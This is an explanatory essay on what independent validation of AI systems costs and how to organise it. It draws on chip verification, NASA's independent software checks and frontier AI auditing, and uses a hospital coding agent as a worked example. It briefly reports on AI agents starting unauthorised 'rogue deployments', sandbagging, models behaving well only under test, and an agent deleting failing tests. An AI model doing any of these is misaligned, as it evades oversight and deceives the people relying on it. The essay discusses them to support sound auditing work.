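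Between 2007 and 2022, the number of verification engineers per project also grew faster than the number of designers, at 6.2 per cent a year compared with 2.7 per cent. At those rates, a project in 2007 had only about six verification engineers for every ten designers.

Individual chip projects vary widely around the average. Those that spend little time on verification usually reuse blocks that have already been verified, while those that spend the most usually contain a lot of new design. AI developers can save less time through reuse, because further training can change any part of a model's behaviour, so a validator can't treat most of the new version as already verified.

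Even after all this work, chips are often not right first time. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of respondents working on conventional chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4 per cent in 2024. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, rejects any single explanation. He points to chips with more processors, more embedded software and more interactions between the two, and asks whether the number of things to verify has grown faster than the methods for verifying them. The chip figures are therefore better evidence of how hard checking can become than of how much assurance a given share of spending provides.

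The surveys are also hard to compare across years. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that recruitment switched in 2024 from industry contact lists to a company that supplies qualified respondents, so the 2022 staffing figures and the 2026 time figure describe somewhat different populations. That is hard to reconcile with Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), which describes that year's sample as drawn from industry lists, excluding Siemens' own customer list to avoid bias. Surveys from before and after the switch put verification at about half of project time, so that figure is probably reliable, but small differences between editions mean little.

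Software in general may need as much checking. Slides by the NASA contractor Dulos quote Hailpern and Santhanam, who wrote in 2002 that debugging, testing and verification can easily take 50 to 75 per cent of development cost. That range is what is possible, not an average. Like the chip figures, it mostly covers checking by people who work for the builder.

### A few per cent for an independent check

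The Space Shuttle provides the clearest measure of what a separate checker costs. The National Research Council put the annual cost of independent verification and validation (IV&V) for the Shuttle's software at $3.2 million, out of about $100 million for developing and assuring it. The $100 million included the builder's own checks, so the 3 per cent spent on IV&V was in addition to substantial internal checking. If half of the other $96.8 million went on internal checking, as it might in a chip project, IV&V received about $1 of every $16 that NASA spent on checking.

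The 3 per cent is what NASA spent, which may have been too little, because the Shuttle office had narrowed the analysis to save money.

Some writers on IV&V give higher figures. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) cites studies in which IV&V added 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of development, and a 1985 report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that put quality assurance as a whole at 5 to 50 per cent. The paper does not name the IV&V studies and has no cost data of its own. The 10 to 15 per cent range is plausible for a full IV&V programme, but it is much weaker evidence than the Shuttle's accounts.

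NASA's later spending is harder to turn into a useful ratio. David Beard, in *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*, reports that IV&V received $43.3 million in fiscal year 2024. That is 0.17 per cent of the agency's total budget for the year, which NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) gives as $24.9 billion. But the total also pays for rockets, salaries and buildings, and NASA requires IV&V only for its most important projects. IV&V spending must be a much higher share of the cost of the software it examines, but nobody can calculate that share from these totals.

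Part of a checking budget goes on overheads. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) reports that the programme cost $37.5 million in fiscal year 2013, of which $12.3 million went on facilities and administration. NASA was paying $3.4 million a year to run a building owned by a body affiliated with West Virginia University. The programme's staff occupied about 20,000 square feet of it, while NASA rented about 27,000 square feet next door for less than $600,000. Counting the programme's full budget as checking would overstate the amount spent on checking by about half.

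The fixed costs mattered because NASA could pay for IV&V on only 13 of the 17 projects it had identified as needing it for fiscal year 2014. The average cost was about $2 million per project. The Inspector General's office estimated that cheaper premises could save up to $9.7 million over four years, enough for roughly one more project a year. NASA instead planned to cut the programme's budget from $39.1 million to $31 million, with nearly all of the cut coming from the checking itself.

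The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed a larger cut. IV&V would receive $13.8 million, 68 per cent less than in 2024, while NASA's total budget would fall by 24 per cent. Congress rejected the overall cut and gave NASA $24.4 billion, according to The Planetary Society's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*. That included $3 billion for the account that has supplied most of IV&V's money, but the account is so much larger than the IV&V programme that its total does not show how much IV&V received. The request still shows that an independent budget can be easy to cut. NASA says that most of its project teams consider their own checks sufficient and do not recognise what independence adds.

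*A practical experience with independent verification and validation* describes a trial by the Software Engineering Laboratory, a group that studied NASA's software development. The laboratory applied independent verification and validation (IV&V) to two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared them with two similar earlier ones on measures such as productivity and reliability. IV&V improved neither the process nor the product. With only two projects on each side, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit, but it is one of the few attempts at a direct comparison.

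Neal and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a Shuttle project that updated flight data on the day of launch. They counted 695 errors in 100 reports written by the outside checkers at Intermetrics. The checkers found 88 per cent of the errors before anyone wrote code in the five software components that had a full set of documents at every stage, but only 25 per cent in the other four. Neal and colleagues concluded that IV&V had reduced costs, because errors are cheaper to fix when found early.

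The data do not fully support that conclusion. Neal and colleagues did not know how serious the errors were, what the checking cost, or how many errors the developers would have caught without help. One of the four authors worked for Intermetrics, and the firm's manager for the project had prepared many of the reports and decided which stage each belonged to. The study is good evidence that checkers need documents early, but much weaker evidence that paying for checkers saves money.

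### The figures side by side

In the table, the last row uses the whole of NASA's budget because a total for the software alone is missing.

| Field and year | What the figure measures | Figure | Who checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2026 | Share of project time spent on verification | About half | Builder's own staff | Siemens EDA |
| Chips, 2018 | Share of project time spent on verification | 53% | Builder's own staff | Semiconductor Engineering |
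| Chips, 2022 | Verification engineers per design engineer at the project's peak | About 1, and sometimes 5 for processors | Builder's own staff | Siemens |
| Chips, 2022 | Share of design engineers' time spent on verification | 49% | Builder's own staff | Siemens |
| Shuttle flight software, about 1992 | IV&V as a share of spending on development and assurance | About 3% | Outside firm paid by the customer's programme office | National Research Council |
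| All NASA IV&V, fiscal year 2024 | IV&V as a share of the agency's whole budget | 0.17% | Independent unit inside the agency, using many contractors | Beard and NASA |

No independent checker in these cases receives anything close to the cost of building. The high figures are all for builders checking their own work. They are evidence that a complex product can need as much checking as design, but not that outsiders should get half the money.

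Banks would be the closest parallel for an independent unit inside a firm, but there seems to be no well-sourced ratio of their validators to their developers. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) recommends that developers carry out some of the early checks, so a count of validators would miss part of the work. The paper also recommends validating riskier models in more depth, so an average cost per model would be a poor guide to the cost of validating the riskiest ones.

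A drug company pays for the trials of its own product and either runs them or hires a contractor, and a regulator then reviews the results. If trials make up a large part of a drug's cost, that would be evidence of heavy checking by and for the developer. Similarly, when aircraft software is certified, the manufacturer's engineers produce most of the evidence that the authority reviews.

An outside body audits a company's accounts. To compare the cost of checking the accounts with the cost of building them, the audit fee should be divided by what the company spends on bookkeeping and financial reporting, but it is usually divided by revenue. A retailer with large sales and simple books could spend a tiny share of its revenue on the audit and still pay its auditor as much as its bookkeepers.

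### Who pays when the product fails

Chip companies check their designs heavily even though no regulator requires it, because they pay for their own mistakes. When a design error reaches the factory, the company has to correct the design, manufacture the chip again and sell it later than planned. It can compare those costs with the wages of another verification engineer.

Neal and colleagues use the software engineer Barry Boehm's estimates of how fast the cost of fixing an error can rise in large software projects. An error that costs $1 to fix while engineers are writing requirements costs $5 in preliminary design, $10 in detailed design, $20 during coding, $40 in system testing and $100 once the software is in use. Applying these multipliers to the errors Intermetrics found gives an average repair cost of about $7.50 for the components with full documents and $17 for the others. The comparison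 is rough, because the components differed and some errors did not exist until someone wrote the code. It still explains why a builder that pays for late repairs will pay for early checks.

The risk of a disastrous failure is not always enough to make a builder or buyer pay for independent checking. The Shuttle office tried to end its contract for independent verification and validation (IV&V) even though a software fault could have killed a crew.

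AI developers bear only part of the cost of failure, for the reasons Shavell gave. The chip companies' example therefore suggests that developers will check thoroughly for faults that customers notice, such as a discharge form that keeps breaking. It gives little reason to expect them to check as thoroughly for harm to other people, where outside validation would add most.

### Whether errors can be fixed after release

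The chip survey gives some evidence that builders don't check far less when they can repair a product later. Of the 604 participants in 2026, 320 worked on conventional chips and 284 on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), which engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Verification took about half of project time across the whole group. It had taken 53 per cent on conventional chips alone in 2018, so FPGA teams are unlikely to spend far less time on it. More serious bugs had also reached production in FPGAs than in the previous survey.

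One possible explanation is that repairing a fault after release is expensive, even when it is technically possible. Someone has to notice the fault, find its cause and test the correction, and customers may already have been harmed.

AI models vary in how easily they can be fixed after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) it has published for anyone to download. Even when the developer can change the model, the repair is harder to contain than a correction to one line of ordinary code, because further training to remove one fault may introduce another. If the vendor retrained its agent overnight after a dosage error, the hospital would have to test the discharge form again as well as the medication screen. The ability to patch reduces the harm from faults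 that people notice quickly, but it is a weak reason to check less before release when the harm is hidden or irreversible.

### Whether anyone can refuse approval

Drug regulators and aviation authorities can keep a product off the market, so companies pay for evidence they might otherwise do without. This mainly raises the developer's spending, and the regulator needs only enough expertise to judge what the developer submits.

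A requirement can weaken when exceptions are available, as happened at NASA. The agency let projects that qualified for independent verification and validation (IV&V) go without it when money ran out. In January 2013, a safety advisory panel asked NASA to set up a formal process for these waivers. A year and a half later, the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the agency's rules still did not explicitly require a project to document why it had accepted the risk. In 2014, four of the 17 projects important enough to qualify had no funding for IV&V.

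Frontier AI developers are required to assess risk but not to obtain permission. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul AI summit commitments all call for assessments of serious risks but largely leave the methods undefined. A company can satisfy a vague requirement cheaply. Unless someone can reject an inadequate assessment, there is little reason to expect AI developers to spend what drug companies spend on checking.

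### Whether the methods are settled

A checking budget is easier to set when people agree on what to check. Engineers often use fault trees for nuclear plants, as the Reactor Safety Study did on a large scale in 1975. They start with an event that must not happen, such as damage to the reactor core, and work backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. They then estimate the probability of each smaller failure and use those estimates to calculate the probability of the event.

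Suppose the hospital applied this method to the risk of a wrong dose appearing on a screen. The agent would have to write the wrong unit, the automated tests would have to miss it, and the engineer would have to approve the change. With invented probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, all three happen in 1 change out of 5,000. This assumes the engineer reviews the change independently of the tests. If the engineer approves everything that passes the tests, the figure rises to 1 in 500. The method shows where another check would help most, and so where to spend money.

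It also requires someone to list the failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, argue that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify and bound how their systems fail, while nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended use. They add that language models can fail in ways that hide the error, and that researchers have not agreed on the best methods. Some researchers are adapting the older techniques. In one framework the paper describes, assessors work through a structured list of hazards, place each risk in a broad band instead of giving it a precise probability, and write down their assumptions.

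This difference limits how far past ratios apply to AI. NASA's checkers used known methods to examine a defined body of code against thousands of written requirements, at $3.2 million a year. Three per cent of a model that cost $1 billion to build would be $30 million, but a validator would have to spend part of that working out which failures to look for and whether its tests could detect them. The Shuttle's 3 per cent is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for frontier AI, at least until the methods mature. For a narrower product, such as an agent that may edit only appointment forms, the hospital can list most of the serious failures itself, and the older ratios are a more reasonable place to start.

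## Deciding what to validate and how thoroughly

Some uses of AI need no outside validation. Kalkar and colleagues separate the question of whether a particular use of a tool needs an evaluation from the question of whether an independent organisation has to carry it out. Sometimes it is enough to have the developer's own tests or proof that the tool complies with a sector's existing rules.

They suggest that outside evaluation is more likely to be worthwhile if the harm would be severe or hard to reverse, if the system handles sensitive data or acts with little human approval, and if it affects many people or vulnerable ones. Their other criteria are whether those people can contest a decision and whether an existing body can assess the system.

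One employer may use a model to screen job applicants while another uses the same model to draft emails. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, and so can't contest the decision. The employer never sees how well rejected applicants would have done, so the model can repeat a mistake across thousands of applications without anyone noticing. When the model drafts an email, somebody normally reads it before sending it. If the second employer later lets the model answer customers' complaints without anyone checking its replies first, that new use may need an evaluation even though the model hasn't changed.

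American bank supervisors sort models similarly. In the 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and other agencies, a model's materiality depends on how much its output matters to the bank's decisions and on what the bank uses it for. For an immaterial model, a bank may do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. The guidance excludes generative AI, but the second employer could still apply the idea by listing the email drafter and noting that sending its drafts without reading them first would trigger a review.

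How thoroughly the hospital should validate the agent's work depends on which part of its software the agent is changing. An engineer can reverse a bad change to a medication screen in minutes, but a nurse may already have given a wrong dose because of it, and that can't be undone. The IT department could check the agent's work itself, but its managers count closed requests, which may discourage thorough checks. There is therefore a good case for outside validation of changes to medication screens, while the hospital's own tests are probably enough for appointment forms.

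Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set these criteria, because validators who set them would be deciding which risks matter and how much work to give themselves. Where no law applies, the buyer has to set them.

### Model, product, deployment or company

If the vendor built its coding agent on a frontier developer's language model, a validator could examine the model, the agent as the vendor sells it, the agent as the hospital uses it, or one of the companies.

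Testing the model can show whether it writes correct code, but leaves out the vendor's instructions, the tools the agent can use and the filters on its output. Testing the product includes those, but not the hospital's twenty-year-old code or its single engineer on call at night. Testing in the hospital covers all of this, but can't show how well the vendor guards its servers or how it decides that an update is ready. An audit of the vendor can examine both, but can't show whether the agent puts the right unit on this hospital's screens.

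The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concentrates on the model and its safeguards. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessors confirming or supplementing internal checks of what a model can do and whether its safeguards against misuse and other dangers work.

*Frontier AI Auditing* instead makes the company the main object of the audit, because an auditor who assesses one part of a company correctly can still misjudge the risk the company poses. The auditor may examine a safe flagship model while riskier versions run inside the company or at particular customers. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may contribute to the same harm when it works through a long series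 of steps as an agent. The company may also protect its public product well but its model weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards.

The paper recommends that auditors avoid these errors by examining a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a company can't account for a large part of its computing power, for example, it may have trained a model that the auditors have never seen.

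METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examined a question that product tests can't answer in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. Some of its evidence concerned this monitoring, which outsiders can't see by testing a public product. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. Participation was voluntary, and any company could have withdrawn without public notice.

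Kalkar and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They write that a finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, a family of models or a brand in general. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company audit helps a regulator decide whether to trust a developer, while a test of the service helps the hospital decide whether to use the agent. The danger is that a vendor will advertise the audit as proof that its agent is fit for hospitals. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that high-risk settings need their own assessments, and adds that an audit of a company further down the supply chain is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying frontier model. Auditing that model matters more for hidden dangers, such as a model that behaves well only under test, than for wrong units, which a validator can check for directly.

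Whoever commissions the work must also decide whether to pay for new facts or for a judgement on existing ones. In the forum post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck complains that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers treat these as one task. Trying to break into a company's network takes different skills from weighing all the evidence about its risks, and Buck sees little reason for one organisation to do both. The complaint is fair, although *Frontier AI Auditing* lets a lead auditor subcontract specialist work. The hospital mainly needs new facts, since nobody has yet tried the agent on the hospital's code.

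Buck also distinguishes assessing a developer's current risks from assessing its readiness for later ones. Current risks may look small until shortly before they become severe, but judging readiness requires disputed assumptions about the future. A hospital can assess only current risks and repeat the test when something changes.

### Turning "safe to deploy" into a testable claim

No test could disprove a vendor's claim that its agent is "safe to deploy" unless the vendor specifies which harms it means and where the agent will work. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) argues that vague terms allow "checkbox compliance", which looks rigorous but ignores real risks.

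The hospital should first name a harm, such as a change that makes a medication screen show the wrong drug, dose or unit. It can then set the evaluation boundary, which means the exact version, configuration, uses and conditions the finding will apply to. The left column below follows the list Kalkar and colleagues recommend, and the details in the right column are invented.

| What to record | Entry for the hospital's agent |
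|---|---|
| System, version and connections | Version 4.2 of the agent, using the language model named in the contract, connected to the hospital's code and automated tests |
| Purpose, permitted and excluded uses, setting | Staff requests to change medication screens; no changes to the dose calculator; tests on a copy of the hospital's systems |
| Users, people affected, who decides | Staff make requests, patients bear the risk, and the on-call engineer approves or rejects each change |
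| Data and tools that affect the result | The hospital's drug list and its existing code |
| Controls | Automated tests, the engineer's approval, and no password for the live patient database |
| Exclusions and their effect | No attempts to trick the agent, so the finding does not cover malicious requests |

Within this boundary, the hospital can replace "safe to deploy" with two claims:

- Of the agent's changes that pass the automated tests, fewer than 1 in 100 make a screen show the wrong drug, dose or unit.
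- The on-call engineer catches at least 9 in 10 of those wrong changes.

If both are true, fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the changes will contain such an error and still get past the tests and the engineer. Testing the agent and the engineer separately also shows the hospital which of the two needs improvement.

Clean runs can't establish the vendor's other claim, that the agent never alters live patient records. The validator should instead check whether the agent has any password or connection that would let it write to the live database, and then try to get round the restriction.

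These claims concern results and controls. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment should cover both a system's outcomes and the process behind it, at every stage of the system's life. In this case, the validator could also check that the vendor reruns its medication tests before each update.

### Recording the plan before testing

Kalkar and colleagues want the validator to record a plan before testing. The plan should state the question, the system version, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. If the validator later changes the plan, the record should show what changed and why. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the same practice, which scientists call pre-registration, because it stops people from fitting the test to its results. Without a plan, a validator who found two wrong units could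 then decide that they were only formatting errors.

For the claim about the agent, the plan might call for 300 new requests that are typical of the hospital's work. Two pharmacists, working separately, would check every screen after a change had passed the automated tests. The plan would also fix what each result means:

- No errors in 300 changes supports the claim, by the rule of three.
- Seven or more errors refutes the claim. At an error rate of 1 in 100, this would occur only about 3 per cent of the time.
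- One to six errors is insufficient evidence. The validator may test more requests only if the plan specifies how many, since otherwise testing could continue until the results happened to look good.

To test the engineer, the validator could plant 29 wrong changes among ordinary ones on the copied system. An engineer who usually catches fewer than 9 in 10 wrong changes would catch all 29 less than 5 per cent of the time. The planted errors must be as hard to spot as the agent's own, or the test will overstate how many of the agent's errors the engineer would catch.

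Kalkar and colleagues insist that "insufficient evidence" should be a valid result of an evaluation. If a validator could only pass or fail an agent and the vendor withheld its logs, the agent might pass by default. Allowing a third result removes the vendor's reason to withhold the logs.

A plan can also be too rigid. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting auditors widen their inquiry when they notice a possible problem, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep a promise without fulfilling its purpose. The Shuttle's programme office restricted its checkers' search in this way and may have missed the Lambert error as a result. As a compromise, Kalkar and colleagues sensibly suggest reporting planned tests separately from exploratory ones. If the validator noticed that the agent sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the code, that would be worth pursuing, but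 the report should make clear that this check was unplanned.

### Deciding when a finding lapses

In principle, a finding lapses when anything inside its boundary changes. This rule is hard to apply to a product that the vendor adjusts every week. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months on average. A yearly validation could therefore be out of date for most of the year.

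*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes more frequent checks on things that change faster. Auditors would review slow-moving matters, such as a company's decision-making, once or twice a year. Each release, training run or incident would prompt its own review, and automated tools would monitor the model's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on and define what counts as a material change. After such a change, the company would lose the certificate or drop to a lower grade. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count.

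The hospital therefore has to write its own rule into the contract. The rule might void the finding if the vendor replaces the language model or gives the agent a new tool, or if the hospital drops the engineer's approval. A change to the agent's instructions might require only another 300 requests, and a new colour scheme on the vendor's control panel would require nothing. The contract should also require the vendor to announce changes in advance, because the hospital may not be able to tell when a different model is writing the code.

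New uses count as changes too. If the hospital lets the agent edit the dose calculator, the old finding doesn't cover that work, even if the agent is identical. A wrong dose on a live screen should also prompt a review, since it may expose a weakness in the tests. An expiry date on the finding is useful because a test method can turn out to be inadequate even if nobody has changed the agent.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

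Auditing a whole frontier developer could take weeks or years, depending on how many of the company's own claims the auditor accepts without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor, so a high level does not mean that the company is safe.

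| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal information | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Repeating some of the company's own tests; checking that the audited model is the one in use; looking for deliberate underperformance; interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
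| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; research into how the models work internally; review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings | Several audit teams working independently; physical tests of hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

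At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The audit can reveal dangerous capabilities that appear in standard tests, but not whether the company does what its documents say. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on first-hand evidence and can detect negligence or a company's selective use of favourable test results, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not lying. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined cheating by a well-resourced company. It borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and one suggested use is to check an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

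The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which it defines as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. It recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might be defined as those that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, according to the paper, and its dates for them are guesses.

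AAL-1, the recommended minimum, is weak by the paper's own reasoning. It covers one system and reveals little about the company as a whole, so it can miss the riskier internal model or the badly protected weights that were the reason for auditing companies in the first place. The paper also acknowledges that it would not count as an audit under some other fields' standards. A buyer should treat a passed AAL-1 audit as a short outside test of one system.

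The choice of level depends mainly on whether the reader of the audit is worried about mistakes or deception. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest errors and carelessness but are unlikely to find fraud. When a company could gain a great deal by hiding something, only the two higher levels would give much protection, and nobody can yet carry out audits at those levels.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

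The AALs apply only to frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves out companies that merely use or integrate other companies' models, on the grounds that improvements at a developer benefit every product built on its models.

Kalkar and colleagues object that independent evaluation is developing around frontier companies and catastrophic risks, while more common harms go unexamined. They think this confuses the company being evaluated with the people who need the evidence. They cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know what happens when their own staff and customers use a tool, and they can't learn that from a test of the underlying model.

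Kalkar and colleagues' table of eight American laws and bills partly supports the complaint. Only three of them, an Illinois law and two federal proposals, provide for regular assessments of frontier developers or their models, and all three concentrate on catastrophic risk. The other five are not limited to it. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only against an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A coding agent whose wrong doses killed ten patients would fall well short of that level of harm.

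The complaint applies less to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which covers cyberattacks, theft, addiction, self-harm, and errors that harm users. But an auditor at the developer's headquarters would not see the hospital's medication screens.

Catastrophic risks deserve special attention. A hospital that uses a model can check for wrong doses itself, but it can't find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether AI agents working inside a developer could escape control. In other industries, strict oversight often began only after a disaster, but with some AI risks the first disaster may be too large to learn from.

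The criteria that Kalkar and colleagues propose for outside evaluation lead to much the same conclusion, since a catastrophe is severe, irreversible and largely outside existing oversight. The criteria also cover hiring and medication, where the harm is smaller but far more likely. Both kinds of work deserve funding. They compete more for money and lawmakers' attention than for staff, since a frontier auditor looking for hidden training runs would not hire a pharmacist who can spot a wrong unit on a screen.

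## Choosing the validator, and what law and public pledges require

After writing down its claims about the coding agent, the hospital has to find someone to test them. Most American laws on AI validation set rules for validators but don't require anyone to hire one. The main exception is an Illinois law, which requires the largest frontier developers to commission an outside audit every year from 2028. The hospital and the vendor each still have to make their own choice.

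### Kinds of validator

| Kind | Examples | Well placed to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Dangerous capabilities, where testers may need secret information | Depends on politics and public pay scales |
| Nonprofit | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio | New or disputed risks, such as deception by a model | Small staff; needs developers' cooperation |
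| Commercial evaluator | Faculty, Vals AI, Irregular | Settled tests that it can repeat on many models | Needs clients to come back |
| Accounting or advisory firm | The large accounting firms, Accenture | Records, approvals and internal controls | Has to hire AI expertise; often sells the client other services |
| Developer's own independent unit | A bank's model validation group | Anything inside the company, at any stage | Has the same top managers as the builders |

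Government institutes have no product to sell, and their testers can work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. But neither the UK institute nor CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, can forbid a company from releasing a model. Kalkar and colleagues warn that political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps can weaken government agencies that might license evaluators. An institute that competes with AI companies for researchers has the same problem.

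The nonprofits mostly specialise. METR studies how well AI agents work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio tests whether models have biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. They can study a danger before anyone will pay to have it tested. Their weakness is that developers set the terms of the testing. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four, although the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, notes that a proper evaluation often needs at least 20.

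Among the commercial evaluators, Vals AI compares models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work, Irregular tests what models can do in a cyberattack, and Faculty is a British AI company that Accenture bought. An accounting firm would probably find out that the vendor had skipped its medication tests before an update, because its staff know how to trace approvals through a company's records, but it probably wouldn't notice a wrong unit on a screen.

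A developer's own unit sees the most, but the hospital would have to take the vendor's word that the unit was free to criticise.

None of the well-known organisations is an obvious choice for the hospital, which needs both pharmacists to look for wrong units and security testers to try to reach the live patient database. Kalkar and colleagues would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, because an organisation that can assess AI tutors in classrooms may know nothing about cyberattacks. If a job needs several skills, they would allow a consortium with one lead organisation accountable for all the work.

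### Tests of a suitable validator

A validator needs skill in checking the particular claim, and the buyer can't yet rely on a certificate to show that skill. Kalkar and colleagues report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist. They suggest borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories give examiners test cases, sometimes hidden among real ones.

The hospital could run a small version of this itself, for example by planting ten wrong units among ordinary medication screens and hiring only a validator who finds at least eight. If each find is independent of the others, a validator who usually catches nine errors in ten will pass about 93 per cent of the time, and one who catches only six in ten will pass about 17 per cent. The exercise would take an afternoon, and the hospital would probably learn more from it than from a list of past clients.

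The hospital should also ask about evaluators' financial interests. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or a close relative directly owns shares in it. The rule matters in AI because developers often pay staff partly in shares, and a researcher who moves from a developer to an evaluator may keep them. The hospital should ask about shares in competitors too, since these can tempt an evaluator to judge the model too harshly.

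A validator should also not sell advice or repairs to the company it is checking. Otherwise it may judge its own repairs, or soften a report to protect a larger consulting contract. American law has barred financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and Kalkar and colleagues want the same for AI. They would still have the validator describe the problem and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it, but leave the fixing to someone else.

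Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but NPR reports that Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. That may be a worse conflict of interest than ordinary consulting, because a finding that Anthropic's models are unsafe could hurt Accenture's own business. Separate teams and separate pay might reduce the problem, but the two companies' press releases did not mention it.

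Conflicts of interest can also arise without payment. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it gets access to their unreleased models and uses AI products without paying for all the computing power. According to NPR, it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees. Disclosure lets readers take the incentive into account, though it doesn't remove it.

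Finally, the validator must keep what it sees confidential. The hospital would hand over a copy of systems that may contain patient records, and the vendor might have to show its code. Kalkar and colleagues want the licensing body to check an evaluator's buildings and computers, and to withdraw the evaluator's licence if it mishandles what it is given. A small team can avoid much of the cost of this security by working on the hospital's own machines and taking nothing away.

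### Evaluators who think like developers

A validator could pass all these tests and still see AI much as the developers do. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors. They cite researchers who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, with shared friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Both groups may therefore overlook the same things, even without dishonesty, because an expert's beliefs can affect which evidence they notice.

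Shared beliefs also reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose each of two evaluators misses 20 per cent of serious flaws. If their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of flaws escape both. If half of each evaluator's misses come from an assumption they share, about 11 per cent escape both.

But expertise is scarce outside these circles. Someone who has never trained a large model may not know where such a model is likely to be weak, and a rule against hiring former developers would exclude many people who do. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents rated technical expertise as the most important condition for credible verification.

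Scarce expertise justifies including some former developers on a validation team, but not filling the team with them. It also matters more for some claims than for others. Few people outside the frontier companies and their evaluators can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, but many pharmacists could check its claims about medicines. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in widening the field, since several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, but the point about skills still holds.

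Nobody has a good way to measure a conflict of belief, but a practical substitute is to make disagreement easier. Kalkar and colleagues want a record that links each finding to the configuration tested, the evidence and the analyst's decisions, so that a reader who doesn't share the evaluator's outlook can see where that outlook affected the result.

### What the laws and bills require

The table gives the position in early October 2026.

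| Measure | Status | Who must undergo a check, and how often | Who checks | Who licenses the checker | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, yearly | A third party the developer hires | Nobody | The developer publishes it; the state can seek fines for the breaches it reveals |
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Nobody | Designated independent verification organisations (IVOs), if hired | Government Operations Agency | No set penalty; a court may consider the audit |
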